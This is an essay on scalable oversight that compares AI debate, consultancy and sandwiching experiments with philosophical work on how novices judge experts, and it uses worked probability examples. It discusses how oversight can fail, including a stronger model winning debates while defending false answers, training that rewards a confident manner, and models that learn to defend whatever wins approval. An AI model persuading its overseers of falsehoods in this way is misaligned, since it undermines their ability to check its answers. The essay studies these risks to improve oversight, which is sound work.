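# How can weaker judges check the arguments of stronger AI systems?

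## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. Anyone who has to accept or reject an argument she could not have written faces a small version of the problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) put 106 freelancers in this position. One of the questions depended on whether a court would admit a piece of hearsay as evidence. Suppose the freelancer who gets it has never studied law. She first guesses between two answers, then reads a long argument for one of them by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. She knows that GPT-4's answers are correct most of the time but not always. She has about twenty minutes to look things up online, without using any other AI system. Then she has to say which answer she thinks is right and how sure she is.

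Rereading the argument will help her only a little. She can learn what it claims and may notice a contradiction, but she cannot check its premises because she does not know which exceptions the hearsay rule has or what each one requires. She would also struggle to tell whether the premises, if true, would settle the matter, and she does not know the objections that a lawyer would think of at once. A fluent argument for the wrong exception would therefore look much the same to her as one for the right exception. She also cannot see from the text how the model arrived at its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a model's explanation can be plausible without describing the process that produced the answer.

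The freelancer in this story is the judge, the person who must decide whether a claim is true after reading arguments about it. In many experiments, the judge is an AI model. GPT-4 is the arguer, the system or person presenting the argument.

### The novice and the two experts

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. *Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, gives the modern version, in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. She lacks the time, money or ability to train in the field, and she has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts enough to judge the experts by. A scientist assessing a colleague can start from his own views, but the novice is more like a juror listening to two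 eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may accept what someone tells her unless she has a stronger reason not to. Goldman observes that this principle is useless when two experts disagree, because the hearer cannot believe both and so needs evidence about the experts themselves.

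A novice can still check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot check its truth from her position, and *exoteric* if she can. A statement can be esoteric because she does not understand it, as most people would not understand a sentence in Lojban (an artificial language, and another subject of the freelancers' questions). It can also be esoteric because she understands it but has no way to check it, as with "A court would admit this statement." The second kind is probably riskier, because understanding a sentence can feel a lot like being able to assess it.

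Whether a statement is esoteric also depends on the novice's time and place. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking at the sky. Much of the work on AI oversight amounts to looking for ways to put the judge in a position to check claims she otherwise could not.

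Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between the experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise by third parties, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman's picture also fits an AI system, but researchers on oversight give lying a more central place than he does. He defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial body of truths in a field and has the skill to answer new questions with them. He discusses lying under the heading of interests, as one distortion among several. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studies experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. If the arguer might be such an expert, the judge needs evidence that it is reporting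 accurately as well as evidence that it knows a great deal.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

*Debate* is the machine counterpart of the two quarrelling experts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems, called debaters, take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the intuition that each debater can focus on a flawed part of the opponent's argument, then on smaller and smaller parts of it, until the human can judge what remains.

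In the original idea, the judge finishes by checking something small, not by deciding which debater seems more expert. In many experiments she could hardly compare their expertise anyway, because both debaters are copies of one model and neither knows more than the other. The experimenters tell each copy which side to take, so if one argues better, the likelier explanation is that its side was easier to defend.

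In *consultancy*, a single arguer with no opponent tries to convince the judge, who can usually ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Zhang and colleagues note that a person reviewing one model's answer outside the laboratory is already in a situation structured like consultancy.

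Consultancy may be too easy for debate to beat, because a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends and a judge who always believes it will be right only half of the time. In *open consultancy* the arguer picks the answer it defends, so a judge who always believes it will be right as often as the arguer is. The freelancers were in a setting of this kind. GPT-4 answered 75% of their questions correctly, so a freelancer who always agreed with it would have scored 75% without doing any research. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer open consultancy as the comparison because it does not handicap the consultant by forcing it to defend answers it would not endorse. They compare it with a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a second model, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why.

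Another baseline is *direct question answering*, in which the judge answers the question without seeing any arguments. Unless researchers have this baseline or a similar one, they can't tell whether a judge who scores 80% after a debate would have scored 80% before it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, make a similar comparison by asking each judge what she believes before she reads anything.

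Many of the judges in this literature are language models rather than people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges because they are cheaper and faster. The study took about five million model calls, a scale no one could have paid people to match. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares human judges with models that play personas. Using models in place of people assumes that the two judge similarly, but a weaker model and a person may both know less than the arguer and still make different mistakes, as the title of the paper by Carro and colleagues suggests.

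### Two ways to be at a disadvantage

Experimenters have two main ways of putting a judge below the arguer, and they are easy to run together.

One is an *information gap*, in which the arguer sees evidence that the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. In each round, the debaters could reveal short quotations totaling at most 1.8% of an average story, and the software marked these as verbatim. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial estimate was within five percentage points of even odds.

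In a *skill gap*, the judge sees everything the arguer sees, but the arguer reasons better. Elasky and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose answers are grids, and showed the judge both the puzzle and the proposed answer. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5%.

A verified quotation can close an information gap by turning an esoteric claim about the story into an exoteric one. The judge could not have found the sentence herself, but once she has it she can read it as well as anyone. A judge with a skill gap already has the whole text. She needs a step small enough for her to follow, and the argument may not contain one. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in many abilities, including reasoning and creativity, so they want experiments to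 go beyond hiding articles from the judge. This seems right, because success with an information gap is good evidence that debate can surface a decisive passage, but much weaker evidence that it can help when no such passage exists.

### How the experimenters know the answer

Experimenters can measure this only if they know more than the judge, so they usually pick questions with known answers. For the stories, Michael and colleagues used only questions that all annotators with unlimited time had answered correctly and most annotators with only 45 seconds had got wrong. For the puzzles, a program compares the answer with a target grid.

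*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a more ambitious design, called *sandwiching*, from an earlier proposal that no one had yet tested. The design uses a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In the paper's medical example, non-clinicians try to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. Experts evaluate the result only once the non-clinicians are convinced that they have succeeded. If the non-clinicians are wrong, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time without the experts, so that people could keep using it with systems that no expert can check.

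Bowman and colleagues simplified this in their own experiment by replacing the experts with questions that had known answers, and Kenton and colleagues did the same. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the fuller version. In it, a non-expert user steers a strong model through a software task, and an expert takes part only to assess the final document.

Both designs need somebody who knows the answer or can at least recognise it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) concerns tasks where no such person exists, because the question spans several specialisms and each specialist can at most rule out an option in her own field. Every measured success therefore comes from tasks whose answers someone could check, which are not the tasks where the problem is worst. The measurements still have value, but someone has to argue that a method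 that worked on those tasks will also work when nobody can check the answer.

### Being right, and being right to be confident

The obvious measure of success is accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the true answer. Bowman and colleagues also ask for justified confidence, meaning that the non-experts should do the task reliably and have good grounds for thinking that they do. A judge who is right 80% of the time but always certain is accurate without having justified confidence, and she will act on her wrong answers as readily as on her right ones.

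Experimenters measure a judge's confidence by asking for probabilities. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, and subtracted 0.05 each time she chose to prolong the debate. Ignoring the penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who goes to 99% scores about −0.01 if she is right and about −6.6 if she is wrong. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting the probability she actually believes rather than overstating her confidence.

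With enough such reports, we can check whether a judge is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the claims she calls 80% likely are true. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't mean that her confidence in any particular answer is justified. A freelancer who knows that GPT-4 is right 75% of the time could report 75% for each of its answers and be perfectly calibrated without assessing any arguments.

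### Three ways to a correct verdict

That freelancer shows why a correct verdict is poor evidence about how the judge reached it. There are three quite different ways.

The judge can *check a claim herself*. If the claim is that an exception to a rule of evidence applies, she can read the exception and see whether it covers the facts. When a claim has many parts, she can check a random sample of them. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If 20 of 200 requirements fail, 29 random checks have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one fails, a single check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so the organiser might as well check the whole list.

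She can *infer reliability* when she cannot assess the premises but has other grounds to think the arguer is likely to be right, such as the way it met an objection or its record on similar questions. Goldman calls a belief formed this way from an argument indirectly justified, and one that rests on the premises themselves directly justified.

The judge can instead *defer*, meaning she accepts the answer because the arguer gave it, and would have accepted the opposite answer from the same arguer just as readily. One of the freelancers, who could not answer a legal question on their own, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", explaining that AI is right more often than not.

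The last two are hard to tell apart, and this freelancer's case is on the border between them. A good record is a reason to trust the system, and Goldman thinks it may be the best reason a novice can have. But a general record of being right three times in four gives her the same reason to trust every answer. She can use it to estimate how often the system is wrong, but not which answers are wrong. To be right more often than the system, she needs evidence that differs between its good answers and its bad ones.

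Deferring can also look like successful oversight. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which judges answer the questions they know and go along with the model on the rest, and they suspect that it explains part of an influential earlier result. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and tosses a coin for the others, so that alone she gets about 70 right. The model gets 75 right, and is as accurate on the questions she knows as on the ones she doesn't. If she uses this strategy, they get 85 right together (her 40, plus three quarters of the remaining 60). That is better than either would do alone, even though she hasn't evaluated a single argument. If the questions were harder for her, so that she knew none of the answers, but the model was as accurate as before, the pair would get 75, the same as the model alone.

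The three are easiest to tell apart on questions where the arguer is wrong. A judge who defers gets all of these questions wrong. A judge who checks can catch some of the errors, but only those in parts of the argument she is able to examine. A judge who infers reliability catches an error only if the arguer shows signs of being wrong, such as struggling to answer an objection, and a sufficiently skilled arguer may show none.

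## Inferring expertise from how someone argues

A novice who cannot check an expert's premises may still learn something from how the expert deals with an opponent. Goldman proposed this in reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had a bleaker view of relying on experts.

### Blind trust and reasons about reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with the many things Hardwig believes without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these, but nobody has time to look into them all. In some cases he might never succeed. After a "desperate and losing struggle" with freshman calculus, he suspects that no amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity.

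Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layman who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief has a good reason to hold it too. This kind of reason is odd because, in his view, it isn't evidence for the belief itself. When Hardwig learns that physicists have evidence for relativity, the case for relativity gets no stronger, and he gains only evidence that the physicists know what they are talking about.

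In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig called this kind of knowledge blind. Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust* that it is blind because people depend on reasons they don't have and only know others to have. Hardwig's example in the earlier paper is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Kappel thinks the cases Hardwig had in mind are harder still, because members of such a team often trust their colleagues without good evidence that they did their parts properly. He argues that such trust can still give people knowledge, as long as they are selective about whom they trust and stop trusting a source when they find evidence against it.

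Goldman objects to the word "blind" because he thinks it implies that a layperson can't be rationally justified in trusting an expert. He asks us to imagine sitting in a parked car with our eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. We would probably believe him. Then we open our eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. We have learned nothing new about the traffic, but we no longer have any reason to believe what he said. Evidence about a speaker can therefore destroy our justification for believing him, and Goldman thinks such evidence can also strengthen that justification.

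He uses R for the expert's reasons for her conclusion. The novice usually lacks some or all of R, as the freelancer with the hearsay question did. But the novice may have other reasons, R\*, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or that they are better than those of the expert's opponent. Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility "short shrift".

The complaint is a little unfair, since R\* is very close to what Hardwig described in 1985. The real disagreement is over how a layperson can get R\*. Hardwig's layman gets it by learning that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, or by asking other experts about her. Hardwig thinks questioning the expert directly would expose only the more obvious quacks. If the layman thinks of an objection, only the experts can judge whether it is sound, and he may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good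 to him. If the best experts disagree with each other, Hardwig thinks the layman should suspend belief or, if he can't, settle the matter on an admittedly nonrational basis. A judge who has only a debate to go on is in much the same position, so Hardwig's view would give her no rational way to choose a winner.

Philosophers also disagree about whether R\* counts as evidence for the expert's conclusion. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence but accepts his point about how much experts depend on one another. Almassi's position seems more useful for a judge who has to report a probability. If she learns that a physicist is reliable, she should become more confident in what the physicist told her, whether or not we call this evidence.

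### Winning an exchange

Goldman gets R\* from an argument through indirect justification. The judge believes the conclusion because the expert argued as someone who knew the subject would. She still has to hear some of the expert's premises but, unlike in direct justification, she doesn't need grounds for believing them.

In Goldman's example, two experts, E1 and E2, disagree in front of a novice, who looks for *dialectical superiority*. E1 presents what looks like a rebuttal each time E2 offers evidence, but E2 never presents one when E1 does. The novice can't tell whether E1's rebuttals are true, or how strongly E1's unanswered evidence supports her conclusion, but E1 still seems to be doing better. Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that E1 has more information about the subject or a better method of using it.

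He says he doesn't mean greater debating skill, and the example partly supports him. An expert who knows the literature will have met the usual objections and will know the usual replies. Someone who has read little of it will sometimes have no reply, and charm won't make up for a study they haven't read. The novice uses E2's failures to answer objections to estimate how much E2 doesn't know.

This is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what one has observed. The novice infers that E1 is the better expert because that would explain the lopsided exchange, and then that E1's conclusion is probably true because better experts are more often right. Either inference can fail on its own. E2 may have been tired, or may know a great deal but be slow to find words for it. Even if E1 knows more, E1 may be wrong about this question.

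Another explanation matters a good deal for AI: E2 may have had nothing to say because E1 was right and there was no good reply. In that case the exchange would reflect the disputed facts more than the experts' abilities. Goldman doesn't need to separate this explanation from the one about expertise, because both give his novice reason to believe E1.

### Putting numbers on the two steps

Goldman gives no numbers, but invented ones can show how much a judge could learn from this inference. Suppose that exactly one of the two experts is right, that the winner of an exchange is the better expert with probability 0.75, and that the better expert is right with probability 0.8. Suppose also that once we know who the better expert is, we learn nothing more about who is right from knowing who won.

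The winner can be right in two ways. She may be the better expert and right, with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, or the worse expert and right because the better one is wrong, with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. She is therefore right with probability 0.65.

That is well short of either of the numbers that went into it. If *d* is the probability that the winner is the better expert, and *e* is the probability that the better expert is right, the same reasoning gives

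*de* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) = 0.5 + 2(*d* − 0.5)(*e* − 0.5).

The judge's gain over a coin toss is a product, so it disappears if either *d* or *e* is 0.5. As long as neither is below 0.5, her accuracy can't exceed the smaller of the two. Even if our judge could always identify the better expert, her accuracy would be only 0.8.

The result also depends on the assumptions. If both experts could be wrong, as they easily could on a question with many possible answers, the winner would usually be less likely to be right. If a true conclusion is easier to defend than a false one, arguing well is evidence for the conclusion beyond what it shows about expertise, and 0.65 is probably too low.

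### Polish, coaching and experts with something to gain

The critics of Goldman's account, starting with Goldman himself, can be read as arguing about the size of *d* and *e*. Goldman calls the speed and smoothness of E1's replies a much more tenuous sign for the novice to use than the pattern of rebuttals. A quick answer suggests that E1 has thought about the point before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He concludes that using indirect justification properly is "a very delicate matter".

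A novice judging an AI system can only partly ignore polish and attend to which points went unanswered. A written transcript has no tone of voice, and the speed of a reply is little evidence of whether the system has considered the point before. But the transcript still conveys fluency and an air of confidence. The judge would also find it hard in practice to separate polish from substance, because a smooth evasion looks more like a rebuttal than a clumsy one does.

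Goldman cites a related warning from Scott Brewer's 1998 *Yale Law Journal* article on scientific testimony in court. Brewer points out that demeanour is an especially poor way for novices to judge experts when people will pay a lot for it. The sophists of ancient Greece worked in such a market, and adversarial legal systems sustain one today. A sign of expertise loses its value once it becomes worth faking. After a law firm has prepared a shy chemist and a confident one for trial, for example, a novice could no longer tell them apart by their manner.

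If both sides buy equally good coaching, demeanour arguably becomes uninformative rather than misleading, and the judge can go back to the content. This only helps if the content contains something she can use, and in court the coaching often won't be equal. Two copies of one AI model would at least have had the same training. But reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles Brewer's market, because it can reward a model for a confident manner whether or not the model knows the answer.

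Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, takes the objection further. He focuses on what he calls *strategic expertise contexts*, where both parties know that one is an expert and the other isn't, and where the expert's interests differ enough from the novice's to give her some reason not to trust him completely. For example, a doctor may want his patient to accept that a bad outcome was unavoidable, or a scientist may want a grant. Guerrero thinks these situations are very common, and perhaps make up most of the cases in which we rely on someone's word.

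In these settings, coaching can make dialectical superiority itself an unreliable sign of expertise, as well as the smooth delivery that accompanies it. A good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even when he has no answer. Because the novice isn't following the content, Guerrero sees "virtually no limit" to how well this could work. In the example, *d* falls towards 0.5.

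Guerrero also separates four questions that a novice might need to answer: whether a person is an expert, whether he is more of an expert than the other person, whether he believes that what he is saying is the truest thing he could say, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. The pattern of rebuttals is mainly evidence about who is the better expert, but a judge wants to know whether the statement is true, and an insincere expert may defend a false one. Suppose that companies often hire the better expert to defend a false position, so that he is on the right side with probability only 0.3. If the winner is still the better expert with probability 0.75, the winner is right with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40, so the judge would do better to believe the loser.

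The best answer to Guerrero seems to be that his coached expert would find a real debate harder, because an opponent can point out that a confident reply was empty. An expert with no answer then has to bluff again, about something more specific. This exposes him only if the judge can eventually see the emptiness for herself, but coaching him is still harder than coaching a witness whom nobody contradicts. Guerrero thinks that novices who only watch experts perform will do poorly, so he proposes new institutions to help them, including a public database of experts' successes and lapses of integrity. This supports using other evidence, such as track records or agreement among experts, alongside the exchange rather than ignoring the exchange.

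### The case for abandoning the problem

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that we should stop looking for criteria that would let a novice choose between experts. He grants that people use criteria like Goldman's and that these are appropriate signs of reliability. But he claims that they can't give a novice who doesn't know whom to trust an independent basis for trusting one side, as Goldman wants.

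Levy has little faith in dialectical superiority as a sign of expertise. It can separate people who know an issue from people who barely know it, and skilled arguers from unskilled ones. But the disputes that trouble us, such as those about climate change, have practised speakers on both sides. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A novice would need to understand the issues to see past the performance, and she lacks that understanding.

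Levy develops this into a more general argument. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert settles a question outside his own field by assessing the evidence himself, as when a virologist declares that lockdowns did more harm than good. Such judgments are usually unreliable, and learning that a judgment was made this way is a reason to stop relying on it. Levy argues that a novice who decides between two experts is doing something very similar, with even less training. To apply any of the criteria well, she would have to settle questions that require expertise, so her verdict is at least as suspect as the trespasser's.

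Levy says that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor more because of her post. Climate sceptics also look at credentials and possible bias, but they start by trusting different institutions and end up trusting different people. He concedes that extending trust in this way has some value, but people can't use it to check whether they trusted the right sources to begin with.

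There are good replies to Levy's argument, though they don't remove the difficulty. Levy mostly discusses disputes that persist, which are a biased sample. A dispute that people could settle quickly by watching two experts argue would seldom become a famous controversy. He also says that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, so his argument leaves open that they might work on ordinary questions that nobody has had reason to obscure. People often ask AI systems questions of this kind. But the systems resemble the practised speakers on both sides of Levy's climate debates, because a capable model can produce a polished case for almost anything.

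There is a more promising reply in a footnote to Levy's paper. He says that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about, including which matters are central to the question. If two lawyers agree that everything depends on whether the speaker was still upset when he spoke, the judge only has to assess the evidence about his state of mind. She doesn't have to master the hearsay rule or work out which lawyer is better. This is close to the hope behind AI debate.

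Levy's own remedy is also compatible with AI debate. He would change the environment so that the signs people use to judge reliability are more accurate, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once helped strangers do business. The rules of an AI debate could be an attempt at this. For instance, when the software marks quotations as verbatim, a judge can trust that mark without first deciding which debater to trust.

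### What the judge must be able to see

All this assumes the judge can tell who won. Goldman's novice cannot assess whether a rebuttal is true, but she still has to recognise it as a rebuttal, which may take more skill than it seems.

Suppose two lawyers are arguing about a bystander's remark after a car crash. One objects that the remark is hearsay. The other replies that the bystander was still in shock when he made it. A lawyer would see at once that this invokes an exception for things people say in the excitement of a startling event. A judge who has never heard of the exception might think the second lawyer had changed the subject. If the second lawyer had replied instead that the bystander later wrote the remark down and signed it, the judge might well think this answered the objection, although signing the remark doesn't by itself stop it being hearsay.

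The easiest thing for a novice to notice about a reply is that there was one. It is harder to see that the reply addresses the same point as the objection, and harder still to see that it would defeat the objection if it were true. Goldman's example seems to require at least some of this last ability. Yet he also says that novices are badly placed to judge how well evidence supports a conclusion, and judging whether a reply would defeat an objection is the same kind of task.

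In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann doubts that dialectical performance has any substantial weight as evidence of expertise. A layperson can observe whether someone raises objections and answers questions, and how quickly, but a quack may do this as well as a real expert, or better. Raising *good* objections and answering *correctly* would be a reliable sign of expertise, but it probably takes an expert to recognize it.

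The dilemma is worse when language models are arguing than when people are. Goldman's novice learns something because E2 never manages to offer a rebuttal. A language model told to respond will nearly always write something with the form of a response, so a judge who counts unanswered points will usually find none on either side. To pick a winner, she has to compare the quality of the replies, which Grundmann thinks a layperson can't do.

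Mistakes at this stage also make the later inferences less reliable. Suppose the judge correctly identifies the winner of an exchange 80% of the time, and her errors have nothing to do with who knows more or who is right. The debater she picks is then the better expert with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 instead of 0.75. That debater is right with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, so the judge has lost most of her advantage over a coin toss.

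Grundmann's dilemma is probably too stark, though, because a judge may have some ability to recognise a good reply, and watching how the opponent responds can improve it. The lawyer who raised the hearsay objection could say, "He signed it, but the rule applies to written statements too." If the judge can look up the rule, she can check that point. She still can't assess the whole legal argument, but she has direct justification for believing that a particular reply failed.

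Goldman's indirect justification therefore seems to depend on some direct justification. The judge doesn't need grounds for believing the experts' premises, but she does need grounds for thinking that a reply answered an objection. At a minimum, she must be able to follow the step that decides the exchange, once the debaters have made it as small as they can. If she can't, she is judging by the debaters' manner, and her verdict is open to all the objections about coaching.

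### When the debaters are copies

Applying Goldman's account to debates between AI systems means extending it, because none of these philosophers was writing about such debates. It helps to consider the account's premises separately.

This inference assumes that the two experts differ in expertise. Two copies of one model don't, so the judge can't learn anything about expertise from who wins. In the worked example, the 0.75 probability that the winner is the better expert becomes 0.5, and the winner is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The 0.8 no longer refers to anything, because neither copy is the better expert. But the result would be the same for any other probability and its complement in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

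Another premise is that each expert defends the conclusion her expertise led her to. Goldman's experts hold the views they argue for, but when experimenters assign the sides, a debater's ability has no bearing on whether its side is true. Suppose we replace the copies with a strong model and a weak one, and flip a coin to decide which answer each defends. The winner may well be the better expert with probability 0.75. But the better expert defends the right answer only half the time, so the winner is right with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. Correctly working out which model is stronger therefore doesn't help the judge tell which answer is right. In practice, the difference in ability could do harm, since the stronger model may win even when it defends the false answer.

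These failures are separate, so fixing one does not fix the other. The inference fails when sides are assigned, even if the models differ. When copies of the same model choose their own sides, part of Goldman's inference still holds, but it concerns the quality of one run's reasoning rather than the model's expertise. Goldman says that the novice may be looking for the expert who has "better deployed his expertise to the question at hand", and two runs of the same model can differ in this. For example, one run might make a slip in a long calculation that the other avoids. If each then defends the answer it reached, the better defence may come from the run with the better calculation.

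More of this inference would hold if two models from different companies reached different answers and each defended its own. That arrangement resembles the dispute between experts that Goldman describes. The critic design that Elasky and colleagues tested also moves in this direction, because nobody tells the critic which side to take. Guerrero's question about sincerity would remain, because a model may have learned to defend answers that win approval. A judge who had correctly identified the more knowledgeable model would still have to ask whether it was using its knowledge to inform her.

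In consultancy the judge hears only one arguer, so she can't compare its performance with another's. She can raise objections herself, but she doesn't know the subject, and a capable arguer could probably answer most of them whether its conclusion was true or false. Hardwig's layman has the same problem. His best objections may fail for reasons he can't see, or may be sound and still receive a convincing reply.

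### When the true side is easier to defend

When two copies of a model argue assigned sides, the judge can still infer that the winner's side was probably easier to defend, perhaps because it was true. In Goldman's account, the judge infers that an expert is good and then that the expert's conclusion is true. Here the judge treats the outcome as direct evidence about the answers, without first judging who is the better expert.

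Suppose a question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and a coin flip decides which debater defends the true one. Let *t* be the probability that the judge thinks that debater won. If she always accepts the winner's answer, she is right with probability *t*, which is better than guessing at random if *t* is above 0.5 and worse if it is below.

To interpret a particular verdict, she also needs to know whether one answer has an advantage regardless of its truth. Suppose she thinks answers A and B are equally likely before the debate, but A is more intuitive. A wins 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If A wins, the probability that it is true is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If B wins, the probability that B is true is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A win for the less intuitive answer is much better evidence, because the intuitive answer often wins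 even when it is false. Over many such questions *t* would be 0.65, the same as in the example about expertise, but for a different reason.

The most basic requirement of this inference is that the debaters have access to the truth. Copies of a model share its mistakes, so if the model firmly believes a falsehood, the copy defending that falsehood will probably have the easier task. Shared mistakes also weaken Levy's suggestion that a judge can build on what the experts agree about. Unlike rival lawyers, who may have reached the same point separately, two copies may concede a point because they inherited the same error.

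Arguing for the truth must also give a debater an advantage it can use. An honest debater might be able to quote the decisive sentence, or ask a question that its opponent can't answer without contradicting itself. A true answer that depends on a long and delicate calculation might give it no such advantage. The false answer must not have a larger advantage, such as being simpler or more flattering to the judge. A one-line falsehood that takes twenty lines to refute may do very well in a debate with a length limit. Researchers use mathematical models of debate to study when honesty can win under idealised rules, and experiments on persuasion to measure how strongly features such as fluency affect real judges.

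The judge must also be able to see the advantage, which takes the minimum skill that Goldman's account requires. If she can't follow the decisive step in the exchange, a true answer that was easy to defend in front of a lawyer may lose that advantage in front of her. So *t* depends on the model, the rules, the subject and the judge, and a value measured for one combination might be quite wrong for another.

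Two copies of a model may have the same abilities but use them differently when their assignments differ. A model trained to be honest might argue half-heartedly for an answer it believes to be false. The true side would then win more often, and *t* would be high only because of this difference in effort. Further training could remove the difference without changing the questions or the judge. Experimenters who see a high *t* would therefore want to know whether the copy defending the falsehood argued as hard as it could.

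Relying on *t* differs from deferring as the freelancer did when leaning towards the AI's answer, because the outcome of a debate can favour one answer over the other. But the judge hasn't necessarily checked anything or shown that either debater is reliable. Her conclusion depends on the procedure being reliable, which doesn't fit neatly into either of Goldman's kinds of justification. If she could follow the decisive step, she also has some direct justification. If she only had the impression that one side did better, her justification depends on whether the side that gives this impression tends to be right.

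She can't find that out from the debate in front of her. She would need a proof that covers debates like this one, or a record of how often the true side won on similar questions with known answers. Suppose *t* is 0.8 on questions people can check and 0.5 on harder ones. Debates on the harder questions would still have winners, and those winners might look just as convincing to her.

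## Reasons to trust that lie outside the argument

A judge who cannot tell from an exchange which side is right can look for evidence elsewhere. Goldman lists four other sources: who else agrees with the arguer, who vouches for it, what it stands to gain and how often it has been right before. Of these, agreement is the most likely to show a freelancer which of GPT-4's answers to doubt, because agreement can vary from one answer to the next.

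### What a second believer adds

Five experts who agree can be no better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a follower's, or a thousand followers', even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. Rumours are similar, since the fifth person to repeat one usually knows no more than the first.

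Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. To update on new evidence, we multiply the odds on a hypothesis H by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Suppose the evidence is that two experts, X and Y, both believe H. The probability that both believe it equals the probability that X does, times the probability that Y does given that X does. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore the product of two fractions:

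P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

The novice gets the first fraction from X alone, so Y contributes only the second. If Y follows X blindly, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, and Y contributes nothing. Y's agreement is also worthless if Y agrees with X only some of the time, say 40%, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right.

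Suppose a novice starts at even odds on a claim H, and expert X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's belief in H raises her odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. If expert Y is just as good and independent of X, Y's agreement raises her odds to 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if Y agrees with X 95% of the time when H is true and 90% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement multiplies her odds by only about 1.06, which raises her probability to 0.81. Even if every further expert multiplied her odds by the same factor, she would need 26 such experts to match one independent expert.

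Disagreement is more informative in this example. Y disagrees with X 5% of the time when H is true and 10% of the time when H is false, so Y's disagreement halves the odds of H and lowers the novice's confidence in it from 0.80 to 0.67. A source that shares most of X's errors is nearly useless for confirming X's claims, but its disagreement can still be a useful warning.

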